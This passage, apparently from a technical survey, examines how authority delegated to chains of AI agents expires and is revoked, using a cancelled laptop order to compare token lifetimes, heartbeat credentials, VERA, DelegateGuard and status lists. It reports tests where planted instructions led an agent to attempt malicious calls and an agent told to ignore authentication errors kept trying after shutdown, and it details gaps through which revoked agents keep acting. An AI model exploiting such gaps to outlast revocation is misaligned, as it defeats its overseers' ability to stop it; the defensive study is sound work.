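| Token lifetime | Longest time an old order stays usable | Tokens per agent |
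|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours 1 minute | 1 |
| 1 hour | 61 minutes | 8 |
| 15 minutes | 16 minutes | 32 |
| 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 96 |
| 30 seconds | 90 seconds | 960 |

Issuing the extra tokens adds little delay. AgentCap takes about 0.07 milliseconds to issue one, while a single step of a language model often takes seconds. The bigger drawback is that agents come to depend on the service that issues the tokens. If it fails for ten minutes, every agent with a five-minute token stops. With one-hour tokens that expire at evenly spread times, only about one agent in six would run out. An agent that stops partway through a job can also leave it incomplete, for example by paying for laptops without arranging the delivery.

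During a long task, the principal may not be there to approve a renewal. If the manager boards a plane at 09:25, an agent that needs her signature every 15 minutes will soon have to stop. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, would keep her long-lived credentials on a server, which uses them on the agents' behalf and gives the agents only short-lived tokens. Sweeney contrasts this with another proposal, in which agents hold refresh tokens that they can exchange for new access while the user is offline. Sweeney's approach is safer if someone breaks into an agent, because the agent has no lasting credential to steal. But under either proposal, the agents can keep working while she is in the air without knowing whether she still wants the laptops.

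AgentCap does not need renewals, since agents request a new token for every call. However, the service that issues the tokens follows written rules. If those rules allow an order for 40 laptops, it will issue a new 30-second token at 09:30, ten minutes after the manager changed the number. A short lifetime helps only if the change reaches the issuer before it issues the next token.

Time limits also do little to prevent misuse within the permitted time. In one of Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's tests, planted instructions led an agent to attempt three malicious calls, and the full system blocked all three. A version that limited only the lifetime and the number of calls let eight calls through before reaching its limit.

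### Renewal and leases

The lease is a well-known early form of renewable time limit. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed it in 1989 for file systems in which many computers keep local copies of the same files. A server grants a computer a lease on a file for a fixed term, during which nobody may change the file unless that computer agrees. If the computer crashes or loses its connection, the server waits for the lease to run out before allowing a change. A computer that still needs the file asks for an extension. Gray and Cheriton found that short leases performed well. As long as the clocks were reasonably accurate, a failure could delay a change but not leave anyone working from an outdated copy. Deochake names two later systems that use the same pattern, Google's Chubby and Apache ZooKeeper, whose clients send regular messages to keep their sessions alive.

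A token with an expiry time resembles a lease but lacks its main guarantee. With a lease, the computer can rely on its copy because the server delays any change until the lease ends. Nothing delays the manager's change at 09:20, so a valid token doesn't guarantee that the order is current. Her company could add that guarantee by making every order binding until its token expires, but then she would have to buy 40 laptops after deciding that she could afford only 25.

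Renewal can still reveal a change if it starts high enough in the chain. A child token cannot outlast its parent, so extending the supplier agent's token beyond 09:35 means first extending the purchasing agent's, and only the assistant can do that. The assistant received the manager's correction at 09:20. Suppose all the delegated tokens lasted five minutes and the assistant had to renew each one. It would have issued its last token for 40 laptops by 09:20, and every token below it would have expired by 09:25. Even with a minute of clock tolerance, the purchase at 09:30 would have failed.

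This works only if the renewing agent knows about the change and takes it into account. If a server automatically extends the purchasing agent's token whenever the agent asks, the chain can keep acting on the order for 40 indefinitely. Bucci and colleagues' example of software that renews a login at 03:00 has the same weakness. The assistant would also keep renewing the order if the manager had changed her mind but not yet told it, so a renewal is evidence only of what the renewing agent knows about the principal's wishes.

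### What current proposals require

Yakung's and Sweeney's proposals and Nelson's *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (2026) are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless its author updates it. All three are the work of individuals, and none is a standard.

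In Nelson's protocol, the user signs a receipt before an agent does anything. The receipt lists what the agent may do and gives a start and an end time. A public log records it, and an independent time-stamping service supplies the official time, so an agent cannot gain time by setting its own clock back. An agent that delegates part of the job issues a sub-receipt, which must fit inside the time window of the parent receipt.

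| Proposal | Lifetime | Child requests more time than its parent has | Clock tolerance | Handovers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yakung | 1 hour by default, 24 hours at most | Shortened to the parent's expiry | 60 seconds recommended, 300 at most | 10 |
| Nelson | Set by the user in each receipt; sessions end after 25 hours | Refused | Up to 300 seconds recommended | 3 by default |
| Sweeney | 15 minutes recommended, 1 hour at most | Refused if the time limit is part of the permission | None given | 5 recommended |

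Whether a rule shortens or refuses an overlong expiry would matter to the supplier agent. At 09:10 the purchasing agent requests 60 minutes for it, but the purchasing agent's own token has only 25 left. Under Yakung's rule, the supplier agent gets 25 minutes and can buy at 09:30. Under Nelson's rule, the longer expiry makes the sub-receipt invalid, and a check just before the purchase rejects it. Refusal exposes a planning mistake that shortening would hide, but the supplier agent may find out only when it tries to buy. Nelson's rules would probably block this chain anyway. Each sub-receipt must permit strictly less than its parent, so a purchasing agent whose receipt covers only this order cannot pass the whole order on.

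Nelson also warns agents before a receipt expires. By default, when a receipt has less than 300 seconds left, the check still permits the action but signals that the agent should seek a new authorisation. The user must always sign the first receipt in a chain, so replacing it means going back to her. If the manager has to sign again at 09:55, she has a chance to notice that the number is wrong. Her new signature is better evidence of what she wants than an automatic renewal, provided she reads what she signs.

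Under Yakung's draft, an agent that needs a person's permission for a handover submits a request, which must expire if nobody answers. If someone approves it, the issuing service must check the parent token again before creating the child token. Otherwise, a manager who approves a morning request at 17:00 could authorize a handover from a token that expired at 10:00.

Payment mandates apply the same idea to shopping. They are signed statements of what an agent may buy, including when the buyer is absent. In the first version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, the mandate describing what the buyer wants and the merchant's signed cart have separate expiry times. This is useful because the two become outdated for different reasons. The manager's request for laptops might stand for a week, while the supplier will hold its price for only an hour. Google's protocol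 is an industry specification, not an IETF standard. Sweeney also lists an individual draft on mandates that people authorise and agents carry out later, but the draft only states the problem.

The drafts may not stay in their present form. Yakung's was due to lapse on 27 September 2026, and Nelson's and Sweeney's are due to lapse on 15 December 2026 and 29 January 2027. According to Sweeney, several dozen individual drafts cover some part of agent identity or delegation. The IETF has also started more formal work. Its OAuth working group took up work on agents acting for users in June 2026, and another group has been discussing whether to adopt a general framework for agent authentication.

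### What agent frameworks enforce

Most developers build agents with existing frameworks, which leave expiry largely to the developer. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. They looked for eight protections, including short-lived credentials and authority that narrows at each hop.

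By default, the three frameworks provided none of the eight. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a language model, and the agent's tool calls went ahead even when they were outside its task. They inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorisation system, and developers can add their own controls. The July 2026 revision of MCP provides for short-lived tokens but does not require agents to narrow authority when they delegate, so nothing in it would produce the 09:35 limit in the laptop order.

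Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells access controls for agents, so they have an interest in finding gaps. But their result for LangGraph agrees with an independent audit, which found that LangGraph does not check the details of each call by default. Services may also enforce less than the written rules require. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools with no authentication, so a token's expiry time would not limit access to those tools.

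Some coding agents also keep a user's approvals across tasks and sessions, so an approval can outlast the job that prompted it.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Deochake's design replaces a fixed deadline with a signal that a parent agent must keep sending. It is for cases where an operator shuts down a misbehaving agent that has already started others. In Deochake's example, a coding agent with 50 sub-agents working on a company's software begins to introduce security flaws. The operator stops the coding agent, but its sub-agents, which Deochake calls "zombie agents", hold one-hour tokens and continue to change the code.

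Under the heartbeat scheme, a sub-agent can use its credential only together with a recent signed message from its parent:

1. **Keys.** The parent has a private identity key. From this it computes a separate key pair for signing heartbeats, and a secret for making its children's keys. It combines the secret with a child's name to get that child's private key, a technique that comes from Bitcoin wallets. The child's credential also contains a hash (a short fingerprint of data) of the parent's public heartbeat key and the child's name, which ties the child to that parent.
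2. **Heartbeat.** The parent divides time into numbered periods of Δh seconds. In each period it signs a hash of its public heartbeat key and the period number, and sends the result to all its children. The message is 168 bytes long.
3. **Proof.** When a child wants to use a service, the service sends it a random challenge. The child signs the challenge together with the period number and the parent's heartbeat signature.
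4. **Local check.** The service checks that the heartbeat is recent enough, that the parent signed it, that the credential ties this child to this parent, and that the child signed the challenge. For this it needs only its own clock and the parent's public heartbeat key, which it stored earlier. It does not have to contact another server.

If the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too, and the last one each child received soon becomes too old, so nobody has to find the children or send them a message.

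Deochake proves a limit on how long this takes. Let Wmax be the greatest age at which a service accepts a heartbeat, and ε the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. Then Wz, the longest time for which a child can still authenticate after its parent stops, satisfies

Wz ≤ Wmax + Δh + ε

The extra Δh is there because the service counts in whole periods. Deochake recommends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds, so services accept heartbeats that are up to three periods old. If the purchasing agent sends a heartbeat at 09:20:00 and stops immediately, services will accept it during that period and the next three, until 09:20:40. If the agent stops at 09:20:09 instead, the heartbeat still expires at 09:20:40, only 31 seconds after the agent stopped. With accurate clocks, the window is between 30 and 40 seconds.

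A service with a slow clock treats heartbeats as newer than they are, which lengthens the window. In Deochake's tests, a clock 30 seconds behind lengthened it from 40 seconds to 70. A fast clock shortens the window and can lock out agents whose parent is still running. The algorithm as printed rejects old heartbeats but not ones numbered far into the future. A parent can announce a shutdown by sending a heartbeat with the highest possible number, and a child could then use that message to authenticate indefinitely. The version Deochake tested also rejected future heartbeats, which prevents this.

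### Tests with working agents

In basic tests without language models, the measured windows were 39.2 seconds against a limit of 40, and 7.8 seconds against a limit of 8 with a faster heartbeat. Deochake then tried the scheme on agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents edited files, reviewed code, queried databases and ran commands in an isolated environment. The checks added 0.71% to the time they took.

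In one test, five workers made tool calls continuously while Deochake shut down the agent in charge of them. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made another 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended, and their tokens had almost an hour left. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then stopped, within the 20-second limit for this setting. The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, so heartbeats stopped them sooner but didn't slow them down before that. At that rate, the recommended 40-second setting would allow up to 160 calls, which may be tolerable for reversible edits but not for payments.

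Deochake also instructed a worker to ignore authentication errors and keep working. With only a software filter to block it, the worker completed 20 tool calls after the shutdown. With heartbeats, it kept trying, but all 10 attempts failed because the services could reject its calls without its cooperation.

The largest test used 49 agents on four levels: one at the top, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. When Deochake stopped the top agent, all the others lost access within the 20-second limit. The slowest coordinator and the slowest worker each took 16.0 seconds and the slowest sub-worker took 15.4, so the delay did not grow with depth in this test.

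The proof does not fully explain this result, because it covers only one parent and its children. So does the printed algorithm, which checks a single heartbeat. If services checked only the immediate parent, a coordinator could continue to send heartbeats after the top agent had stopped, and its workers would keep their access. There are two ways to prevent this:

- **Check every ancestor.** The service requires a recent heartbeat from each agent above the caller. All the agents then lose access at about the same time, however deep the chain is.
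- **Stop level by level.** Each agent stops sending heartbeats once its own parent's become too old. The delays can then add up, to as much as 120 seconds for three hops at the recommended setting.

The flat measurements fit the first method, as does Deochake's remark that a service must check more signatures in deeper chains. But the paper does not specify the check on every ancestor or prove a limit for it. In a smaller test with three levels, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, which exceeds the 8-second limit by little enough to be a measurement delay. Anyone who needs a guarantee for a long chain would still have to specify the check and prove it.

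Deochake's main result is that heartbeats shorten the window 90-fold compared with one-hour tokens, from 3,600 seconds to 40. Compared with five-minute certificates, the improvement is 7.5-fold, and a 30-second token like AgentCap's would expire sooner than the last heartbeat if the clocks were accurate. The heartbeat's advantage over very short tokens is mainly practical. One signature every 10 seconds serves all of a parent's children, and no central service has to issue each agent 960 tokens during a working day.

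Adopting the scheme gradually could make matters worse. Deochake suggests giving ordinary OAuth tokens a long lifetime, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeat sets the real limit. A service that has not added the heartbeat check would treat the token as valid for the full 24 hours.

### Stolen keys and network cuts

A thief who copies a child's key and its latest heartbeat can act as that child, but only while new heartbeats keep arriving. In Deochake's test, the thief and the real child both lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent stopped. Shutting out the thief is harder while the parent keeps running. Deochake proposes that the parent stop sending heartbeats to the affected child, but every child receives the same heartbeat, so another agent could pass it to the thief.

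Someone who steals the parent's heartbeat key can produce new heartbeats indefinitely, and the only remedy is to tell every service to stop trusting the key, which requires a working network. Deochake proposes keeping the key in secure hardware that never releases it. The parent's identity key needs the same protection, because anyone who has it can compute the heartbeat key. Secure hardware does not stop a hijacked parent from using the key normally. The parent will keep sending heartbeats until someone notices and shuts it down, so the total exposure is the time to detect the problem plus the window.

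The effect of a network cut depends on where it happens. A service cut off from the rest of the network can still check heartbeats from any agent that reaches it. But if a parent loses contact with its children, they lose access within about 40 seconds, just as they would if the operator had stopped the parent, and the service cannot tell which of these happened. Deochake prefers to stop agents when in doubt, so a minute of network trouble can halt work that everyone still wants.

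Occasional lost messages cause fewer problems. In a simulation of 100 children, losing 10% of heartbeats led services to refuse 0.15% of legitimate requests, and losing 30% led them to refuse 1.24%. The simulation treated losses as independent, but real failures often affect many messages at once. When agents relayed heartbeats to one another instead, the number of contacts mattered most. With three contacts per agent, services refused about 11% of legitimate requests because some agents never received a heartbeat. With five contacts, they refused none.

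Parents can also prepare heartbeats in advance to cover a planned disconnection. With three extra periods prepared, refusals at 10% loss fell from 0.15% to 0.01%. However, children that already hold the next 30 seconds of heartbeats can use them after their parent stops, although Deochake describes the method as no less safe. At the recommended setting, the window in which children can keep acting after the parent stops would grow from 40 seconds to about 70, unless someone tells the services to reject the parent's key.

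### A running parent and an unwanted task

A heartbeat shows that the parent was running a few seconds ago. It contains no information about the task, because the parent signs only its own public key and a period number. When the manager cuts the laptop order to 25 at 09:20, the assistant and the purchasing agent keep running normally and sending heartbeats. At 09:30 the supplier agent presents a heartbeat less than 10 seconds old, passes every check and buys 40 laptops.

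The scheme can also stop an order that the manager still wants. If the purchasing agent runs only for the length of its own task, it may shut down at 09:11, after passing the order on. The supplier agent then loses its access before 09:12 and cannot buy anything at 09:30, even if the manager never changed the number. To prevent this, the purchasing agent would have to keep running until the supplier agent had finished.

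Deochake suggests adding a hash of the agent's authorised context to each heartbeat, but has not built or tested this extension. If that context included the current order, the assistant could stop sending heartbeats for 40 laptops at 09:20 and start sending them for 25. The supplier agent would lose its authority for the old order within about 40 seconds, well before the purchase. Each task would need its own heartbeat, and the assistant would have to recognise that the manager's new message replaced the old order.

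## Revoking one delegation without cutting off the wrong agents

Stopping a parent agent's heartbeats cuts off every agent that depends on it. If the manager wants, for example, to cancel only the laptops while the same agents carry on with other work, she needs to withdraw a single delegation. Someone then has to work out which agents lose authority, and that information has to reach every service that accepts their tokens.

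### Which agents lose authority

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) treats delegations as a graph in which each agent is a node and each delegation is an arrow from the agent that delegates to the agent that receives. The arrows start from roots, which are parties that verifiers already trust, such as the manager. An agent has authority if at least one path of valid delegations leads to it from a root. Agents sometimes call each other in loops, but VERA records each call as a new event, so the arrows never form a circle.

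Suppose someone withdraws a delegation e from a graph G. VERA's rule is:

agents that lose authority = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents with a path from a root, and the backslash means "except". The rule therefore selects the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it, because every path to them ran through e. An agent with even one path that avoids e keeps its authority. A program can find the selected agents by searching the graph twice, which took about 2 milliseconds for 2,000 agents.

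Simpler rules go wrong in two ways. For the first, suppose that the head of facilities has an agent that buys furniture. The furniture agent and the manager's assistant both allow the purchasing agent to place orders on the company's account, and the purchasing agent passes that permission to the supplier agent:

- manager → assistant → purchasing agent → supplier agent
- head of facilities → furniture agent → purchasing agent → supplier agent

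At 09:20 the manager cancels the laptops, and the assistant withdraws its delegation to the purchasing agent. A common rule revokes the whole subtree, which here includes the purchasing agent and the supplier agent below it, so the furniture order fails. Liu and colleagues call this mistake over-revocation. Under VERA's rule, both agents keep their authority because both still have a path from the head of facilities.

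The opposite mistake, under-revocation, leaves an agent with authority it should have lost. Suppose the example had no head of facilities or furniture agent, and the supplier agent belonged to an outside procurement firm. When the assistant withdraws its delegation, the purchasing agent and the supplier agent both lose their only delegation path. But if the revocation covers only agents at the manager's company, it reaches the purchasing agent and not the supplier agent, which can still buy laptops at 09:30. Many existing systems have this limit because each organisation runs its own. An OAuth token, for example, can be revoked only at the server that issued it.

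| Rule | Shared purchasing agent | Supplier agent at another firm |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | Cuts off nobody (correct) | Cuts off both agents (correct) |
| Revoke the whole subtree | Cuts off two agents that still have authority | Cuts off both agents (correct) |
| Revoke only within the company | Cuts off two agents that still have authority | Misses the supplier agent |

### Withdrawing several delegations at once

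Suppose the company falls out with the supplier, and the assistant and the furniture agent withdraw their delegations to the purchasing agent at the same time. A program that checks each withdrawal separately and combines the results will wrongly report that no agent loses authority, because each check still finds a path through the other delegation. With both delegations gone, the purchasing agent and the supplier agent have no path at all, so both lose authority.

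The correct calculation removes the whole set of withdrawn delegations, R, before searching the graph again:

agents that lose authority = reach(G) \ reach(G without R)

Processing the withdrawals one at a time also works if the program deletes each delegation from the graph before considering the next. The error comes from checking every withdrawal against the original graph, which could easily happen when two servers process withdrawals at the same time.

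Liu and colleagues measured the error on 200 random graphs of 80 agents, withdrawing two to four of a shared agent's incoming delegations together. Combining the answers for each delegation separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of the 39,991 sets tested. Results from random graphs are weak evidence about real companies, but the error would tend to happen at a bad time, because companies withdraw many delegations together when someone has stolen a key or a project is closing.

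### How often the rules disagree

To compare the rules on working agent software, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. Seven were separate workflows, and the other 18 were variations on customer support. They recorded each call from one agent to another that carried a stated permission, which gave 2,000 signed delegations over the 500 runs. They then rebuilt the graphs and withdrew delegations to see which agents each rule would cut off.

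Of the 25 combinations, 13 had an agent with more than one delegator, and 8 had an agent shared across organisations. Across 1,960 withdrawals, revoking the subtree was right 35.7% of the time. Revoking only within one organisation was right 49.0% of the time, and it missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have reached another organisation. In the 320 cases where the withdrawal left a shared agent with another valid delegator, subtree revocation always cut off that agent and VERA never did.

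VERA was certain to score 100% because its rule defined the right answer. The 20 repeats check that the recording software is reliable but add no new workflows, so the evidence about how often agents share delegators comes from 25 combinations that the researchers chose. They also examined 28 LangGraph applications by other developers and found an agent with several possible callers in 31 of the 47 graphs they extracted. Sharing therefore looks common, though the code shows only which agents can call which, not whether anyone withdraws a delegation.

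### Checking the answer without seeing the whole graph

A company that holds the complete graph can get the same answers by rechecking every agent. VERA is for verifiers that lack the graph, such as the supplier, which has no business knowing about all the company's agents. The supplier receives three kinds of signed evidence:

1. A list of every agent that had authority before the withdrawal, so that nobody can leave one out.
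2. For each agent that keeps its authority, one valid path from a root.
3. For each agent that loses it, a complete list of the delegations that agent had accepted, signed by the organisation that runs it.

The supplier checks that each agent is listed as either surviving or cut off, and that no valid delegation leads from a surviving agent to one listed as cut off. Without the lists of accepted delegations, someone could hide the furniture agent's delegation and make the purchasing agent look cut off. In one test, VERA rejected all 40 attempts to do this.

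Checking the evidence took just under half a second with 2,000 agents. A verifier does this once per revocation, not at every call, so the delay hardly matters. The evidence discloses only modestly less than the full signed graph. It was about two thirds the size, and the supplier still sees a list of all the agents.

### Keeping authority and keeping the job

Under VERA's rule, an agent keeps its authority as long as one valid delegation path remains. If a company requires both the manager and the finance department to approve purchases, withdrawing either approval should stop the purchasing agent. VERA's rule would let the agent keep its authority if the other approval remained, so such a company needs a different rule.

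The shared purchasing agent rightly keeps its permission to place orders, because the furniture agent also delegated to it, but it may still have the laptop order on its list. If both delegations permit "orders on the company's account", it could buy the cancelled laptops with authority that came from the head of facilities. Naming the goods covered by each delegation would prevent this, because laptops and furniture would then have separate graphs, and the laptop graph would show both agents cut off.

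Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, address this problem by recording which root each piece of work relies on. For every live piece of authority, their system lists the smallest sets of roots that could support it. For the purchasing agent, these would be {manager} and {head of facilities}. If purchases needed joint approval, the only set would contain both people, so the method also covers the case that VERA leaves out. The system also records which set the work is currently using.

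When the manager withdraws her authority, furniture orders continue because they rely on the head of facilities. The laptop order relies on the manager, so it must stop unless the system explicitly switches it to a set that excludes her and is sufficient on its own. Zhu and Wang require the switch to happen in one indivisible step and leave a record. Otherwise, they point out, a shared agent could launder withdrawn authority. Their design also covers work already in a queue, which revoking a token does not stop.

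### Revoking tokens instead of agents

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) revokes a whole subtree of capability tokens rather than agents. A monitor, separate from the language model, keeps a table of all the tokens, listing each one's holder, purpose, limits and parent token. Revoking a token also revokes all its descendants. Before every action, the monitor checks that the agent's token and all its ancestors are still active. This catches a dormant agent that starts a task after someone has cancelled the job above it.

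A token has at most one parent, so the tokens form a tree even when the agents do not. The purchasing agent would hold one token from the assistant and another from the furniture agent, and revoking the laptop token would leave the furniture token valid. But if the supplier agent's only token descends from the laptop token, it needs a new one before it can order furniture, whereas VERA would let it continue. DelegateGuard therefore tends to stop too much work, while VERA tends to let too much continue. For purchases, it seems better to risk stopping too much, since a new token takes almost no effort to issue and an unwanted order means paying for 40 laptops.

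Tran-Truong and colleagues tested revocation in five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling, summarising a contract, reviewing code and updating customer records. In each, they cancelled the main task, then had a worker agent try to send the data it had originally been allowed to send. DelegateGuard denied all five attempts, while a fixed list of permitted destinations allowed them because each destination was still on the list.

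A larger benchmark contained 45 attacks, 15 of which used revoked authority. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. When the researchers added an outside address to the permitted destinations, 30 attacks succeeded, but the 15 with revoked authority still failed. As Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge, the benchmark mostly confirms that the program follows its own rules, because any correct monitor would block these attacks. The prototype also has no expiry times, so a token stays valid until someone revokes it, and the monitor can stop only the calls that pass through it.

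DelegateGuard uses one monitor both to record revocations and to check every action, so an agent's next action after a revocation fails. Few delegation chains have this advantage. If the manager's company, the procurement firm and the supplier each do their own checks, they have to notify each other of the revocation.

### How a service finds out

*Provable Authority* (2026) requires either a live check or a signed status, whose maximum age depends on the risk, to establish that nobody has revoked a token since it was issued. A service that checks tokens entirely offline has neither, and *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes revocation in that case as extremely hard or even impossible.

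The most direct method, which OAuth calls introspection, is for a service to ask the issuer about a token each time an agent presents it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) notes that services may store the answers to save time, but a revoked token then keeps working until the stored answer expires. Storing nothing removes this delay but increases traffic and the load on the issuer's server. The issuer also gets a record of where and when each agent uses its token.

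Web certificates have long relied on revocation lists, which are signed lists of withdrawn certificates that the issuer publishes regularly. Anyone checking a certificate downloads the list, so the issuer does not learn which certificate they are checking. However, the list grows with every revocation and becomes unwieldy for large systems.

*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a more compact version, which the IETF has approved and is preparing to publish as a standard. Each token contains a web address and a position number. The address leads to a signed, compressed list, and the bit at that position shows whether the token is valid. At one bit per token, a list of a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. Two bits per token allow a "suspended" status, which would suit an order that the manager wants to put on hold. A service downloads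 the whole list, so the issuer cannot tell which token prompted the download unless it gives every token its own list.

All three methods require the service to fetch the information. Alternatively, the issuer can send it out as soon as something changes. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines a common way to do this. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final version in September 2025, along with a companion specification, *OpenID CAEP 1.0*, which defines the messages, including one for a revoked session. According to the companion specification, the messages can concern "human or robotic users".

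| Method | Delay | What has to keep working | What the issuer can see | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online check | Almost none, unless the service stores answers | The issuer's server, at every check | Each use of each token | The service gets no answer and must refuse the agent or take a risk |
| Revocation list | Until the next download | Regular publication | That a service downloaded the list | The last list remains usable until it expires |
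| Status list | Until the next download | Regular publication | That a service downloaded the list | The last list remains usable until it expires |
| Pushed event | Short, if delivery succeeds | The sender, the receiver and every link between them | Which services subscribe | The service hears nothing, just as when there are no revocations |

Pushed events are the fastest method that does not require a check at every call, but they handle network failure worst, because a service that misses an event gets no warning that its information is out of date. A service that cannot fetch a status list can detect that its copy is getting old, and Looker and colleagues advise services to reject a token if any step of the status check fails. With heartbeats, authority ends when the signals stop. Senders of pushed events can hold them until a connection returns, but a contributor to the OpenID Foundation's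 *openid/sharedsignals* (2025) discussions noted a practical limit on how many they can hold.

Delegation chains complicate all four methods because the status of one token does not reveal the status of the tokens above it. If the assistant revokes the purchasing agent's token, the supplier agent's token may still be listed as valid. Either someone marks every token that has lost its support, using a rule such as VERA's or DelegateGuard's, or the supplier checks every delegation back to the manager. Checking the whole chain online adds delay at each hop, but a single download of a status list may cover the chain if all the tokens have the same issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls the problem largely unsolved for tokens that agents delegate offline, since the issuer may not know that the later tokens exist.

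### Delivered but not enforced

VERA leaves delivery to other systems. Two of its three designers took up the subject later, in work with Danping Zhang. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a pushed revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sender puts a signed message in its queue.
3. The receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver checks the message and stores it.
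5. Every gateway, the software that allows or refuses agents' calls, blocks the revoked authority and confirms that it has done so.
6. No forbidden call takes effect during a set period afterwards.

A sender typically sees only the first three stages, so it could easily report success after the third. To show what can go wrong, Liu, Yu and Zhang set up 16 computers with eight gateways and two receivers, A and B, each responsible for four gateways. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent the revocations. The researchers then blocked the connection between receiver B and its gateways and left everything else running.

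Receiver B acknowledged and stored each revocation, so Keycloak recorded a successful delivery. B's four gateways did not receive it and allowed all 112 of their calls, each of which created a file or a database entry. Receiver A's gateways refused the other 113. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of computers. When the researchers restored the connection, all eight gateways refused every call. The failure rate of 112 in 225 results from cutting off half the gateways, so it does not measure how often such faults happen.

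They also tested the fault on a working agent that used GPT-4.1-mini for ten file and database tasks, revoking its authority just after its first call. In 20 runs with a complete revocation, the agent made 31 more calls, and the gateways refused them all. In 20 runs with the fault, it made 344 more calls, all of which went through, and 145 of them changed files or data.

The sender's records are the same whether or not the gateways have blocked the agent, so it needs confirmation from each gateway, and even that can be misleading. In a test with eight scenarios, only one of which was a complete revocation, a rule that accepted the receiver's stored copy as proof was wrong in seven. A rule that waited for every gateway's confirmation was wrong in five, for example when a forbidden action had already taken effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang's own monitor, which also checks files and databases for such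 effects, judged all eight correctly. But it covers only the gateways on its list, and a company may not have a complete list of its suppliers' gateways.

A second delivery route does not always fix the fault. Keycloak also lets receivers collect messages themselves, but they cannot collect a pushed message they have already acknowledged. A separate repair route helped in a simulation of 1,000 gateways in which the normal route failed for a fifth of them. With pushed messages and repair, each gateway let through an average of 0.9 revoked calls, compared with 50.5 when gateways regularly checked a shared log. The repairs took about eight messages per gateway, rising to 9.5 when the normal route failed for half the gateways, which exceeded the researchers' preset limit of 8.1.

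### How long a revoked agent can keep acting

An agent can keep using revoked authority for at most the sum of the delays before the revocation reaches the gateway. Suppose the issuer updates its status list every five minutes, and the supplier downloads the list and keeps each copy for five minutes. The manager cancels the laptops at 09:20:00. The other delays in the table are assumptions, and each row gives the worst case.

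| Step | Longest delay | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| The cancellation reaches the issuer, which records it | 1 minute | 09:21:00 |
| The issuer publishes its next list | 5 minutes | 09:26:00 |
| The supplier replaces its old copy | 5 minutes | 09:31:00 |
| The supplier's gateway applies the new status | 30 seconds | 09:31:30 |
| **Total** | **11 minutes 30 seconds** | |

The purchase at 09:30 can therefore still go through. The third row includes five minutes because the supplier may have downloaded the old list just before the new one came out. Looker and colleagues also describe a stricter method, in which a service counts the five minutes from when the issuer signed the list. The supplier would then fetch the new list at about 09:26:00, and its gateway would refuse the order from about 09:26:30 onward. They recommend the looser method for ordinary use because it spreads out the downloads,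 but for purchases the stricter one is worth the extra load.

If the supplier loses its connection to the issuer, it can rely on its old copy of the status list until the list expires. A list that expires 15 minutes after signing could remain valid until 09:36:00, or 09:36:30 at the gateway. The supplier agent's own token sets another limit, since the supplier stops accepting it at 09:36:00. With pushed events and no status list, the token's expiry would be the only limit during a network failure. It therefore makes sense to use pushed events for speed and short expiry times in case the events fail.

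For agents that act many times, the number of actions matters more than the minutes. Liu, Yu and Jiang suggest a budget of

v × (TTL + δ)

where v is the number of actions per unit of time, TTL is how long a service keeps an old status, and δ is how long the revocation takes to arrive. The workers in Deochake's heartbeat test made about four calls a second. At that rate, 11 minutes and 30 seconds is enough for 2,760 calls. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends limiting the number of operations for each credential, so that a late revocation can do only a known amount of harm. For the supplier agent the limit could be a single order, but that order could still be for 40 laptops.

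## Stopping work that has already been handed on

Limiting the supplier agent to one order does not help if it has already placed that order when someone revokes its token. Revoking the token stops the agent's next call, but the purchase can go ahead without the token or another call if the order is already, for example, a message in a queue or a job that another company has scheduled.

### The laptop order in a queue

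Suppose the supplier processes orders in batches, and the supplier agent submits the order for 40 laptops well before the next batch.

| Time | Event | What can still cause the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 09:12 | The supplier agent submits the order. The supplier's ordering service checks the token and accepts. | A message in the supplier's queue |
| 09:14 | A warehouse program reads the message, reserves 40 laptops and schedules the sale for 09:30. | A reservation and a scheduled job |
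| 09:15 | The supplier agent finishes its task and shuts down. | The reservation and the job |
| 09:20 | The manager withdraws the order. The purchasing agent asks the ordering service to cancel it. | The reservation and the job |
| 09:21 | The ordering service acknowledges the request and leaves it for the warehouse program, which next looks for cancellations at 10:00. The issuer revokes every token in the chain. | The reservation and the job |
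| 09:30 | The job runs, and the company has bought 40 laptops. | Nothing, because the purchase has happened |

The ordering service checked the token at 09:12, when it was valid, and the scheduled job had no instruction to check it again. Zhu and Wang call the message, the reservation and the job "carriers", meaning things that can hold authority and pass it on or use it later. Their other examples include timers, retry records and tokens issued to further agents.

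By 09:21 the company has an acknowledgement, a stopped process and a revoked token, but each proves less than the manager would probably assume.

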